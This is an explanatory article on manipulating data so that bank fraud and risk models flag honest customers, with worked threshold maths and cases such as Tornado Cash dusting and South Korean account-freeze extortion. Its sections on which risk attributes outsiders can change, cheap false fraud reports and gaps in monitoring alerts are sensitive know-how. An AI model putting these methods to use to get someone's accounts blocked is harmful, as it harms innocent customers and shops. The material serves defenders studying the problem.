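# Manipulated transaction data that makes fraud and risk models flag honest customers, and how such data is screened, held and reviewed

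## How a fraud model reaches a decision and what a false alarm costs

A fraud model is a program that reads a row of data about a payment, account or order and returns a number for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Banks, card processors and online shops use these models to decide which business to accept, usually within a fraction of a second. Risk models make related predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. Both learn from past records, and both mistakenly pass some fraud and flag some honest customers. An honest customer or payment that the model flags is called a false positive, or false alarm.

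Most people who attack fraud models want fraud to pass, such as a payment on a stolen card. But someone can also alter the data a model reads or learns from so that it flags legitimate transactions. The result is an induced false positive, a false alarm caused on purpose.

### One payment, from raw fields to a decision

Suppose a customer buys headphones for $180 on a website. She orders from a phone she bought two days ago and has them sent to her office in another city. The request that reaches her bank contains raw fields such as the amount, currency, time, a code for the type of merchant, the sales channel and some data about the device. There can be a great many fields. The Spanish bank BBVA needed a 59-page dictionary to describe what it recorded about each card transaction, including whether the terminal could print, as Wedge, Kanter and colleagues reported in *Solving the "false positives"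 problem in fraud prediction* (2017).

Raw fields alone carry limited information about fraud, because $180 is routine on one card and unusual on another. The bank's software therefore compares the payment with stored history and computes derived features. Three of them matter for the headphones: a frequency count (she has made three payments in the past hour), the device age (the bank first saw this phone two days ago), and the distance from her billing address (300 km). Any input column that raises or lowers the score is called a risk attribute. All three raise her score, though she has done nothing wrong.

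*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale version of this arrangement at a European retail bank. The model uses 87 features in four groups: transaction attributes; location; device and authentication; and counts and sums over the past hour, day and week, which the software compares with each cardholder's own baseline. It scores about 4.2 million payments a day and has 200 milliseconds for each, including the time to compute the features. The paper calls the system "representative" and does not name the bank, so its numbers are better read as typical values, not audited ones.

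Some derived features depend on what other people do. In the model that *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes, the number of distinct senders to the receiving account ranked ninth in influence among 79 inputs, and an account holder has little control over who sends money in. Derived features can also be out of date. Wedge and colleagues found that a bank could refresh its card-history features only once every 35 days and lose just 0.05 of precision. Refreshing less often saves computation, but it also suggests that a distorted history value could stay in use for weeks.

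The fraud system then compares the score with one or more thresholds and approves payments with low scores. When a score is above the operating threshold, the system that Mestre and colleagues describe blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst's queue, depending on the amount and the model's confidence. The bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent only later, if at all, typically when a cardholder reports it. BBVA's fraud reports carried no transaction number, so Wedge and colleagues had to match them to payments by card, date and amount. They matched 111,897 of 122,913 reports of card-number fraud. Such matches become the labels used to train the next version of the model.

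### Why the scorer is usually a set of trees

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the columns, such as whether the device age is under seven days and then whether there were more than two payments in the past hour. XGBoost, a widely used software library, builds hundreds of small trees and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Mestre and colleagues' bank uses 250 trees, each at most six tests deep.

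Every tree contributes a small positive or negative number. The software adds these to a starting value on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of fraud, and converts the total back into a probability. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a sensible starting value is ln(0.002/0.998), about −6.2. If the new phone, the distance and the burst of payments together add 3.5, the total is −2.7, and the headphone purchase has a fraud probability of 6.2%.

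The reasons for using tree models are mostly practical. Payment data mixes dollar amounts, country codes and blanks. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a retail-banking study, uses XGBoost because it handles missing values, learns how columns interact and trains quickly on ordinary processors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* also cites compatibility with TreeSHAP, a method that divides a tree model's score into one contribution per column, which is what an investigator wants to see. Even *FraudTransformer* (2025), which proposes a rival design, treats boosted trees as strong, fast baselines because they make good use of hand-built features.

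Tree models are not always the most accurate choice. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared tree models, neural networks and pretrained "foundation" models on 3,030 datasets of rows and columns and found that no type consistently did best. In the *TabArena* benchmark (2025), deep learning caught up with boosted trees when it had more computing time and could combine several models.

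Tampering with an input changes a decision tree's output only when it moves the value across one of the tree's split points. Cutting a device's age from 400 days to 90 may have no effect, while cutting it from eight days to six may change the score a good deal.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent and 998,000 are honest. Its model flags 80% of the frauds, a share called recall, and 0.5% of the honest payments, a share called the false positive rate.

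| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 6,590 | 993,410 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 1,600 out of 6,590, or about 24%. About three of every four flagged customers are therefore honest, even though the model correctly clears 99.5% of honest payments. Fraud is so rare that the 0.5% of honest payments wrongly flagged outnumber the fraudulent payments caught. Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a bank that flagged nothing would make only 2,000 mistakes a day, compared with 5,390 with the model, while catching no fraud.

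Real systems have false positive rates both above and below the one in this example. Mestre and colleagues report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83, with fraud at 0.08% of payments. If their test data had the same share of fraud as the live stream, these figures imply a false positive rate near 0.03%, or roughly 1,100 false alarms a day.

If an attacker raised the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1%, false alarms would double to 9,980 and precision would fall to about 14%. Recall would stay at 80%, so a team that watched only for missed fraud would not notice the change. An attack on a single shop would be even harder to detect. If the shop had 1,000 honest payments a day, of which the model normally flagged five, an attacker who got all 1,000 flagged would make the shop lose all its card sales, but the bank-wide false positive rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

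### Where to draw the line

The standard rule for setting the threshold goes back to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*; Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the steps. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed fraud, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the payment costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because the block is a mistake only if the payment was honest. Approving it costs p × c_FN on average. The bank should block when blocking is no dearer:

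(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Moving the terms in p to one side gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so the rule is to block when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking a payment is a 10% probability of fraud. Nine out of ten payments at that threshold are honest, but blocking them is still rational. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) puts the cost of a missed fraud (c_FN) in the numerator of the threshold formula. This cannot be right, because it would raise the threshold to 90% here and make the bank more lenient as missed fraud became more expensive.

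Elkan's example uses card payments, with costs that vary with the amount. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraud, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer with a refusal, earns 2% of the amount by approving an honest payment, and loses the whole amount by approving a fraud. For the $180 headphones, a false alarm costs $23.60 (the $20 for annoyance plus the forgone $3.60) and a missed fraud costs $200. The threshold for refusing the purchase is therefore a fraud probability of 23.6/223.6, or about 10.6%. At 6.2%, the purchase is approved. If somebody alters one risk attribute so that the trees add a further 0.7, the probability rises to 11.8% and the bank refuses an honest customer. For a $2,000 purchase the threshold would be only 2.9%, so a much smaller error could lead the bank to refuse an honest customer.

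The threshold depends on whose costs the formula includes. Wedge and colleagues estimated a card-issuing bank's loss from a false alarm by assuming that half of wrongly refused sales never return to the card, and that the bank loses interchange on those sales, a 1.75% fee it would have received from the shop's bank. For a $180 sale, the estimated loss is $1.58. If a missed fraud costs the bank $180, the threshold drops to about 0.9%, low enough that the bank refuses the headphones purchase with no attacker involved. The estimate leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customer's embarrassment. It also puts the threshold close to the scores of many honest payments, which presumably makes false positives easier to induce.

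The rule requires a real probability, which a model's raw score may not be. Engineers often give the rare fraud records extra weight in training, which inflates the scores. If a model still ranks payments correctly, Ling and Sheng describe how to choose a threshold by trying many on held-out portions of the training data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

### What wrongly declined payments cost in practice

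Merchants report false alarm rates far above the 0.5% in the running example. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 65% of merchants put their false positive rate on online orders between 2% and 10%, most of them toward the lower end. The survey covered 1,278 merchant professionals in 37 countries, according to the Merchant Risk Council (2026), a trade association that worked on it with Visa. Some of the gap is to be expected, because online orders are riskier than card payments in general (the same merchants put fraud at 3.5% of orders). The figures are also partly guesses, because a merchant that turns away an honest buyer seldom finds out that the buyer was honest.

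*The Smart Approval Advantage* (van Wezel and Shipper, 2026) estimates that false declines cost the industry US$213 billion worldwide in 2025 and will cost US$297 billion by 2029. This consultancy estimate draws on interviews with card issuers and processors, but the published summary shows no calculation, so it is safer to treat it as a rough order of magnitude. The paper describes a plausible mechanism, in which a cardholder whose payment fails often switches to another card without complaining and keeps using it. Neither the survey nor the estimate separates ordinary model error from false alarms that somebody caused.

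The BBVA study is too old to describe current systems, but it shows unusually clearly that a model can raise fewer false alarms and still cost more overall. Wedge and colleagues tested on 1.852 million transactions, where the bank's existing system raised 289,124 false alarms at a precision of 0.1166. Their model, a different kind of tree ensemble fed with automatically generated card-history features, raised only 53,592 at a precision of 0.41 and a similar recall. But it cost €678,283, against €444,560 for the bank's system, because the frauds it missed were large. They then weighted each score by the payment amount and set a new threshold. False alarms rose to 133,254, still 54% below the bank's system, and the total cost fell to €255,066.

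These were all ordinary false positives, with no attacker involved. The test used only cards that had suffered at least one fraud, which raised fraud to about 2.3% of transactions and increased the measured precision. If fraud made up 0.2% of transactions and the error rates stayed the same, a precision of 0.41 would fall to about 0.06.

### Attacks that hide fraud and attacks that cause false alarms

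Evasion means altering a fraudulent record so that the model passes it as legitimate. An availability attack stops a system from serving its legitimate users, which for a fraud model means making it flag them. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks by the type of error they exploit. Availability attacks exploit false positives to deny service, while integrity attacks exploit false negatives, the frauds that the model misses. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same division for security software and adds that a steady stream of false positives can strain the system that has to process them. In a bank, much of that strain would fall on the review queue. Both papers present these categories as definitions, not as measurements of how often such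 attacks succeed.

An attacker with either goal can change a record when the model scores it. The attacker can also act earlier, by inserting or altering training records and labels so that the model learns the wrong boundary between fraudulent and honest transactions, which is called poisoning.

| | To get fraud passed | To get honest business flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At scoring time | A thief spaces out payments on a stolen card to keep the frequency count low (evasion) | Someone adds activity to an honest account so that its frequency count jumps |
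| In the training data | False "legitimate" labels teach the model to accept a fraud pattern | False "fraud" labels teach the model to distrust an honest pattern |

A change at scoring time harms the records that carry it, while poisoned training data can harm every later payment that resembles the poisoned records until the bank finds the bad data and retrains the model.

Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning is practical against fraud detection. They argue that the training set is generally not available online, and that production systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters could hardly inject enough to affect the model. They have in mind criminals who want fraud to pass, and who must therefore influence a very large set of honest records. Someone who wants false alarms can target the much smaller set of fraud records. In the running example, 20 false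 fraud reports a day would be 0.002% of all payments but would add 1% to the day's 2,000 frauds. If the reports all concerned one kind of honest customer, they could make up a much larger share of the evidence about that kind of customer.

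## Which risk attributes outsiders can change and who gains from a false alarm

A bank's model learns from fraud reports written by cardholders. The customer fills in some of the other data columns, strangers can change others by sending money, and a few come only from the bank's own records. To get an honest customer flagged, someone has to change at least one column that raises her risk score.

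### Who writes each risk attribute

| Who writes it | Examples | How an outsider's action reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Delivery address, declared income, device type | Someone who takes over her account can place orders in her name from a strange device |
| The counterparty (the other side of a payment) | Number of distinct senders to an account | Anyone who has the account number can send money to it |
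| A third party | Fraud reports, shared blocklists, credit scores from outside agencies | A cardholder disputes a genuine payment, or another firm puts a customer's phone number on a list |
| The institution alone | Account age, scores from the bank's other models | Only through a break-in or a bribed employee, or indirectly, by changing the data behind a score |

Researchers use the term "mutable feature" for a field that the attacker can change, and their experiments often use a mask that lists the columns an attack may alter. Which fields are mutable depends on who the attacker and the target are. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) treated 28 of the 33 columns in a set of home-loan applications as changeable, including income, car ownership and outside credit scores. Their attacker is the applicant, who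 wants the loan. A stranger who wanted her refused could not edit the income on her form, though he might damage her credit score by running up debt in her name.

Some risk attributes describe a place instead of a person. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the recent fraud rate at a payment terminal, which customers and fraudsters generally do not know. This hinders a thief trying to stay just under the threshold, but someone who wants to cause false alarms needs to know only that more fraud makes the terminal look riskier. If a terminal handles 500 payments in the period and one is fraudulent, the rate is 0.2%. Four more frauds raise it to about 1%, and the higher rate counts against every honest customer who pays there.

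The customer can do little about data that other people supply. She can correct a delivery address, but she usually cannot refuse a bank transfer and learns of it only after it arrives. She does not see the blocklist that another firm shares with her bank, and the bank is unlikely to mention it when refusing her payment. The bank can see these values but may have no reason to doubt them. For example, a transfer from a stranger is real even if it was sent only to make the account look bad.

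### Control and incentive

Almeida, writing for the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, says a model is open to manipulation when users have some control over its features and somebody has an incentive to change the result. He adds that real-time models are at greater risk because the firm often acts on the score immediately, without anyone checking it.

His examples are borrowers who want loans and thieves who want purchases approved, so the person who controls the feature is also the person whose record it is. For an induced false positive, the first condition has to cover anyone who can change the feature, including people who are not customers.

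Almeida suggests an alert that fires when the rate of refused card purchases over six hours falls more than 20% below the previous week's figure. Induced false positives would raise that rate, so they would never trigger the alert. A matching alert for rises would help, but the bank would have to count refusals separately for each shop to notice an attack on a single one.

Almeida also recommends a switch that lets engineers tighten the decision threshold quickly during an attack. That is sensible when fraud is getting through, but if the attacker wants false alarms, a stricter threshold would produce more of them.

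### Who would want a false alarm

Online advertising, a related field, has a clear example of extortion. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a site that covers computer crime, published an email to a website owner who earned money from AdSense, Google's programme for placing ads on other people's sites. The sender demanded $5,000 in bitcoin and threatened to flood the site with automated visits and ad clicks until Google's anti-fraud systems suspended the owner's account if the owner didn't pay.

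The owner thought the threat was probably empty, although his AdSense reports showed a substantial rise in invalid traffic over the previous month. Google told Krebs that such sabotage is "extremely rare in practice" and that it has safeguards against it. There is no proof that the sender carried out the threat. Criminals in South Korea have used a similar tactic, sending strangers money to get their bank accounts frozen.

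Harming competitors has led to criminal prosecution at least once, in a case involving sellers on Amazon. The U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment alleging that bribed Amazon employees and contractors used their inside access to suspend rival sellers' accounts. According to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023), a Seattle court sentenced two of the defendants in September 2023, and they had also attacked competitors with fake reviews. The insiders could suspend accounts themselves, so no one had to fool a model.

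Fake reviews come closer to an induced false positive, since outsiders can post them. Longreads' *Amazon frown* describes sellers using Amazon's misconduct rules as weapons. After Amazon cracked down on fake five-star reviews, somebody gave a seller named Plansky a burst of them, presumably to make him look like the cheat. A British seller claimed on a forum that a competitor had used a few buyer accounts against him before Amazon blocked his own account. PPC Land reported the claim, which remains unverified.

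Someone, probably in protest, sent small sums to celebrities' wallets from Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service then under US sanctions.

A fraudster might also cause false alarms to keep reviewers busy while real fraud goes through, but this motive is best treated as a hypothesis.

An attacker could plausibly use false alarms to pressure a firm into loosening its thresholds. If an attacker doubled the false alarms in the running example, the bank would have 11,580 alerts a day instead of 6,590. To return to its old workload, it would have to raise the threshold enough to remove 4,990 alerts, some of which would probably be real fraud. But the attacker would pay for the whole campaign while every other fraudster benefited for free, so the tactic would make most sense for a large criminal group.

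### What an attack costs and what it earns

Much of the research on attacking models grew out of work on images, where the attacker tries to change a picture so slightly that nobody notices. Kireev and colleagues argue that similarity is the wrong measure for rows of transaction data. Is a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone a small change? There is no good answer, and a thief has no reason to care. He cares about what the change costs him and what he earns if it works. They therefore define the utility of an attack as

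u = g − c,

where g is the attacker's gain from a successful attack and c is the total cost of the fields he changes. He goes ahead if u reaches the smallest profit he will accept.

In experiments on a public set of card transactions, the cost of faking the device type was set at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of card at $20, the last based on darknet market prices. Successful attacks on undefended models earned about $10 to $125 each on average, depending on the model. The experiments measured missed fraud and counted the payment amount as the attacker's gain.

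The cost of changing an attribute depends on whether the attacker is altering his own record or somebody else's. A person can easily fake the device on his own payment, but changing the device on a stranger's payment means taking over her phone or account. An outsider can raise the number of senders to her account with a few small transfers, but has no obvious way to lower it. Kireev and colleagues' definition can handle this difference because it allows raising a value to cost more or less than lowering it.

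Sabotaging a competitor for profit looks unprofitable unless the attacker can capture a good share of the lost sales or attack very cheaply. Suppose a card processor wrongly flags a shop, which loses $20,000 in sales. If a tenth of those sales go to a rival who keeps 20% as profit, he gains $400. An attack that costs him $300 would then earn him $100. But if the attack works only one time in three, his expected gain drops to about $133, which is less than the attack costs.

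An extortionist can do better, since he may not need to attack anyone. If one website owner in 500 paid the $5,000 demanded in the AdSense email, each email would bring in $10 on average, even if the sender had no bots. The formula is harder to apply to a protester, because his gain is not money.

Kireev and colleagues use the attacker's gain to decide which records most need protection, so their defence concentrates on high-value payments. That is reasonable against thieves, but it could miss a saboteur, because a $2 transfer may be enough to make an account look suspicious.

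### The case that such attacks are improbable

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies should not train models specially to resist altered inputs. Such models can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones, and they usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Raff and colleagues consider attacks improbable in most business settings and think better procedures around the model can often manage the remaining risk.

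Their cost model compares the two choices. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and q the share of all predictions that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its expected cost per prediction is

c_n(1 − q)(1 − A) + c_a q.

The robust model makes mistakes at the rate 1 − A + z on honest and attacked inputs alike, and costs

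(1 − A + z) × [c_n(1 − q) + c_a q].

Setting the two equal gives the break-even condition

c_a q(A − z) = c_n(1 − q)z.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this reduces to z = qA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. With an extra training cost of D per prediction, the robust model is worth using only if each mistake costs at least D/(qA − z). If z is larger than qA, the robust model never saves money.

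Kireev and colleagues' results provide realistic values for z. They tested the crudest defence, blanking out every column the attacker can change. On card transactions, this reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. With equal costs, the defence would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than 9% of predictions. On a set of Twitter accounts used to test bot detection, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, and the break-even share was about 0.26%. The card figures come from a test where guessing scores 50%, so they do not apply directly to live payments, but the comparison shows that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which columns are removed.

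The answer also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose every payment in the running example is for $180. On Wedge and colleagues' estimate, a false alarm costs the bank $1.58, and a missed fraud costs it the full $180. The bank's average mistake then costs about $14.80, more than nine times as much as an induced false alarm. With the accuracy figures for card transactions, attacks would have to make up nearly half of all payments before blanking those columns saved the bank money. For a shop that loses all its card sales, an induced false alarm could plausibly cost ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, and the break-even share would then be about 1%. A bank can follow the cost model correctly and still leave the shop exposed, because the bank doesn't bear most of the loss.

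The low attack rates are less well supported than the algebra. Raff and colleagues assigned them by judgement and checked the argument against eight case studies, none of which involved an attacker who wanted a false alarm. They also left out attacks that relied only on human effort, which would exclude a person who sends money to somebody else's account. The attacks they have in mind often need detailed knowledge of the model. They cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge. An attacker who wants a false alarm may need less knowledge, because he only has to make the record look worse and doesn't have to keep a fraud working while he changes it. How much easier this makes the attack is an open question.

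Some of the sceptics' arguments still hold. Raff and colleagues point out that attackers prefer easier routes to the same result, and the Amazon bribes fit this well. Lunghi and colleagues add that a firm that overestimates the threat may sacrifice accuracy and end up with more of the false alarms it was trying to prevent.

But Raff and colleagues exclude banks from their reassurance. They say financial institutions, governments and suppliers of widely used models should take attacks seriously because a successful one can be so profitable. That reasoning is about theft and has little bearing on sabotage, where the attacker may earn almost nothing from the bank.

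### Purchases made by AI agents

Honest orders can also start to look suspicious without an attacker. If the customer asks an AI agent to buy her headphones, she may never visit the shop's website herself. Speakers at a webinar summarised by The Paypers, a payments-industry publication, warned that the shop might then receive no location or device data. A representative of the marketplace Kinguin said that shops had already lost useful signs of a mismatch around 2019 and 2020, when they dropped some checkout fields to make buying easier.

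Whether the missing data causes false positives depends on what the model learned from missing values in its training data. XGBoost, for example, sends missing values down whichever branch of a tree worked better in training. If most past orders without device data came from malicious bots, missing device data will raise an honest customer's score. Many customers' orders might also arrive from the same agent company's servers, and a count of orders per network address could treat them as coming from a single buyer.

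These effects are plausible, but the webinar summary contains no measurements of them. One speaker was the product chief of Ravelin, which sells fraud-prevention software. Ravelin's approach is to collect whatever signals the agent provides and verify the agent's identity where possible. That could restore some of the missing information, but the company running the agent would then supply risk attributes that used to come from the customer's phone, and the customer might have no way to correct them.

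## Unsolicited payments that get other people's accounts blocked

A stranger can link another person's account to a crime by paying into it. Someone did this to hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets in August 2022, and criminals in South Korea do it to bank accounts. The recipients lost access to a service or to their own money because of payments they had not asked for.

Fixed rules and a vendor's risk flags caused the blocks in both cases, so neither is a demonstrated attack on a learned model. Both cases still involved real induced false positives, and a fraud model could easily take a link to known fraud as an input.

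### Tornado Cash and the wallets that received 0.1 ETH

Tornado Cash is a mixer, software that pools cryptocurrency from many people and pays it out again so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose money went where. It runs as a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted it for laundering the proceeds of cybercrime, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. But anyone who deposits money can have the contracts pay it to any Ethereum address, as TRM Labs, a company that sells risk data about such addresses, explained soon afterwards, and the owner of that address plays no part in the payment.

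Within days somebody used the mixer to send small sums to more than 600 addresses, a practice known as dusting. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* attributes the count to the analytics firm PeckShield. Many of the addresses belonged to public figures, including the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase and, according to Finneseth's *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned*, the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022) says each wallet received 0.1 ETH, while Blockworks gives the sum as 0.01 ETH, then worth $19.25. At that exchange rate, 600 payments would have cost the sender roughly $115,000 at the higher amount or $11,500 at the lower.

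In TRM's data, an address has ownership risk if it belongs to a sanctioned party, counterparty risk if it has transacted with one, and indirect risk if money has passed between the two through other addresses. The payments changed one attribute of each dusted wallet, which now had counterparty risk.

Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, had just connected its website to TRM's data, and the site turned some of the recipients away. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, and the newsletter writer Anthony Sassano both reported that Aave had blocked them. The websites of two other services, Uniswap and Balancer, reportedly blocked users too. On sites like these, a flag was in effect enough to block a user. TRM notes that sites like Aave's often run with very little human involvement, whereas large centralised exchanges typically have compliance staff who review an alert before acting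 on it.

Each firm chose to block the recipients as a matter of its own policy. The Treasury had listed 45 addresses connected with Tornado Cash, and the celebrities' wallets were not among them, so Finneseth overstated the law in writing that the sanctions required firms to block every address that had interacted with the mixer. The firms did have a strong reason to be cautious, because a firm can owe civil penalties for a sanctions violation even if it had no way of knowing about it. Under the threshold formula from cost-sensitive learning, a firm that puts the cost of a violation at 1,000 times the cost of losing a visitor should block once the probability of a violation reaches about 0.1%.

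The harm was fairly small. Aave's block applied only to its website. As CryptoSlate's *Aave confirms TRM Labs API blocked “dusted” Ethereum wallets* pointed out, the underlying contracts stayed open, so users could still reach their funds through a command line or their own copy of the site. That wouldn't have helped someone who didn't know how to do either. Sun reported his block on a Friday, and by the following Monday Aave said it had fixed the problem.

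### Whether the data or Aave's use of it was at fault

CryptoSlate attributed the error to TRM's data, reporting that TRM's ban list had included the dusted wallets and that the "falsely flagged" addresses had since been removed. The Block reported instead that Aave blamed a misconfiguration in its own connection to TRM. According to Blockworks, Aave first pointed to TRM's service and later clarified that the service had made no incorrect calls. TRM said it blocks nobody, since its customers choose which kinds of risk to retrieve and what to do about them.

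Separating the flag from the decision to block resolves much of the disagreement. The flag was accurate, because a sanctioned contract had paid the wallet, but it was a poor reason to block the owner. Aave could have avoided blocking the recipients by asking TRM only for ownership risk or by setting a minimum amount. TRM also offered a filter that ignored transactions from before the sanctions began, but it would not have helped because the dust arrived afterwards.

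Still, the data had no column separating deliberate users of the mixer from people who had merely received money from it, so a customer could not use the data to block only the deliberate users. TRM said it was developing such a column. It also said that, without guidance from regulators, dismissing suspected dust would expose its customers to risk.

The Block and TRM use "indirect" differently. The Block describes the blocked wallets as having only "indirect" interactions with the mixer, Tornado Cash. TRM calls a payment straight from Tornado Cash a counterparty link, and uses "indirect" only when other addresses stand in between. An engineer could easily pick the wrong setting because of this difference, although there is no evidence that this happened at Aave.

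### What the Treasury said about unsolicited transfers

The Treasury responded on 13 September 2022 with a set of questions and answers, which Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022) reproduced in full. The Treasury said sanctions rules "technically" applied to dust, so an American recipient was supposed to report it to the government as blocked property. But if the recipient had no other connection to sanctions, the Treasury would not prioritize punishing late reports. TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ 1078*, an annotated entry in a sanctions-law database, called this position notable and unusual because it treated money in a stranger's wallet as property in which Tornado Cash still had an interest. Anyone with some cryptocurrency could therefore impose a legal duty on an American by sending it to them through the mixer.

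The guidance dealt with the recipient's paperwork but not with how a platform should treat a wallet that had received unsolicited money, a question TRM had raised in August. The Treasury amended the guidance in November, but Orrick InfoBytes (2022) still summarises it as a clarification of reporting duties.

The sanctions on Tornado Cash have since ended. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because smart contracts that nobody can alter are not "property" under the relevant law, according to Willkie (2025). The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* explains that the department called the removal discretionary and that the plaintiffs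 worried it could list the mixer again. One founder, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list under the North Korea programme, according to the DeFi Education Fund.

A change like this does not automatically update stored data. If a column records whether the source was under sanctions on the day of the payment, the wallets from August 2022 will keep a positive value forever. If the column looks up the source's current status, the value clears when the list changes, but the firm loses the record of who dealt with the mixer while that was illegal. A firm that needs both the status on the payment date and the current status has to store them separately.

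### Frozen bank accounts in South Korea

The South Korean cases arise under a law against voice phishing, telephone scams in which criminals talk people into transferring money. Scammers move the money on quickly, so the law is designed for speed. Under the *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-based Financial Fraud* (the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, including the 2023 amendments), a victim can ask either the sending or the receiving bank for relief. If the receiving bank checks the transaction and suspects fraud, it must immediately suspend payments from the whole account.

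Criminals send money from a voice-phishing crime to an uninvolved person's account, which links the account to a reported fraud. Once the bank freezes the account, they demand payment for getting the freeze lifted. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) described this practice in an announcement covered by Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*. In another version, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?*, the perpetrator sends his own money and then falsely tells the bank that a scammer tricked him. Some perpetrators want revenge rather than money.

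If the perpetrator lies about being a victim, a bank trying to catch the abuse can look for signs that the report is false. That check doesn't help when the money comes from a real crime, because the victim's report is accurate and their money did land in the account. The only error is inferring that the account holder was involved.

The bank has good reason to suspend an account before investigating. If it ignores a valid request to suspend and someone loses money as a result, it must cover the loss and can be fined up to 10 million won. It can also be fined for failing to lift a suspension when the law requires it to, but the Act requires no comparable compensation for an account holder whose account it freezes by mistake.

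*Unknown Money in Your Account?* says the bank freezes the disputed deposit and also halts all remote transactions in the account holder's name. The FSS acknowledged that these restrictions had lasted for months. In one case the article describes, a man received 1 million won from a stranger on a Friday night. Over the next three days, the stranger sent him repeated 1-won payments with messages threatening a police report. The article advises recipients to avoid contact with the sender and return the money through the bank, because spending it could lead to an embezzlement charge.

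Nobody has published a count of how many blocked accounts belong to bystanders. Banks suspended 27,652 accounts in 2023 and 32,409 in 2024, a rise of 17%, but these figures include accounts that scammers used. More recent figures don't separate out bystanders either. The five biggest banks froze 72,128 accounts between January and May 2026, up from 32,683 in the same months of 2025 (Lee, 2026, *KB Kookmin Bank, Shinhan Bank and Peers See Fraud-Linked Account Freezes*). Industry officials attributed the increase to new kinds of fraud such as investment scams. The two sets of figures probably count different things, since the five banks' total for five months of 2025 is already higher than the earlier set's total for all of 2024.

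### Getting an account released

After a suspension, the FSS publishes a notice that starts a process for returning money to victims. The account holder can object from the day of the suspension until two months after that notice. (*Unknown Money in Your Account?* counts the two months from the suspension, which gives the safer deadline.) If she does nothing, she loses her claim to the sum named in the notice, and the money goes towards refunds. A bystander may not mind losing a deposit that was never hers, but the freeze on everything else hurts her.

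Under the 2023 text, the holder can object by showing either that the account was not used for fraud or that she received the money lawfully, for instance as payment for goods. Neither ground fits a bystander well when the deposit came from a real phishing victim. The Act defines an account exploited for fraud as one that received a victim's money, which hers did, and she has no invoice because she sold nothing. The evidence she needs includes transaction records, saved messages, police documents and proof that she has no connection to the sender, which is hard to provide.

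Even a good objection could take time, because the bank had to tell the phishing victim about the objection and then keep the account suspended for two months, unless the account holder's explanation was full and well supported. A false request for relief carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. That penalty may deter people who invent a scam, but it doesn't apply to an honest victim whose money someone else diverted.

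South Korea amended the law in February 2024, effective 28 August that year. It created a faster relief procedure that covers cases where someone abuses account suspensions to make threats, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Damage from Easy Remittance Abuse to Be Blocked Faster*. Banks must also run systems that detect voice phishing and keep, for five years, records of the temporary holds they place.

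In May 2026, after the amendment, the FSS still described long delays and the lack of a standard deadline for reviewing objections. It announced that banks would in principle complete a review within five business days. A bank can add five more if it needs further documents and then another three, for a maximum of 13. A simplified review applies when the deposit is small, the account has no earlier suspensions and its other transactions are clearly living expenses. The bank must then promptly release everything except the disputed deposit.

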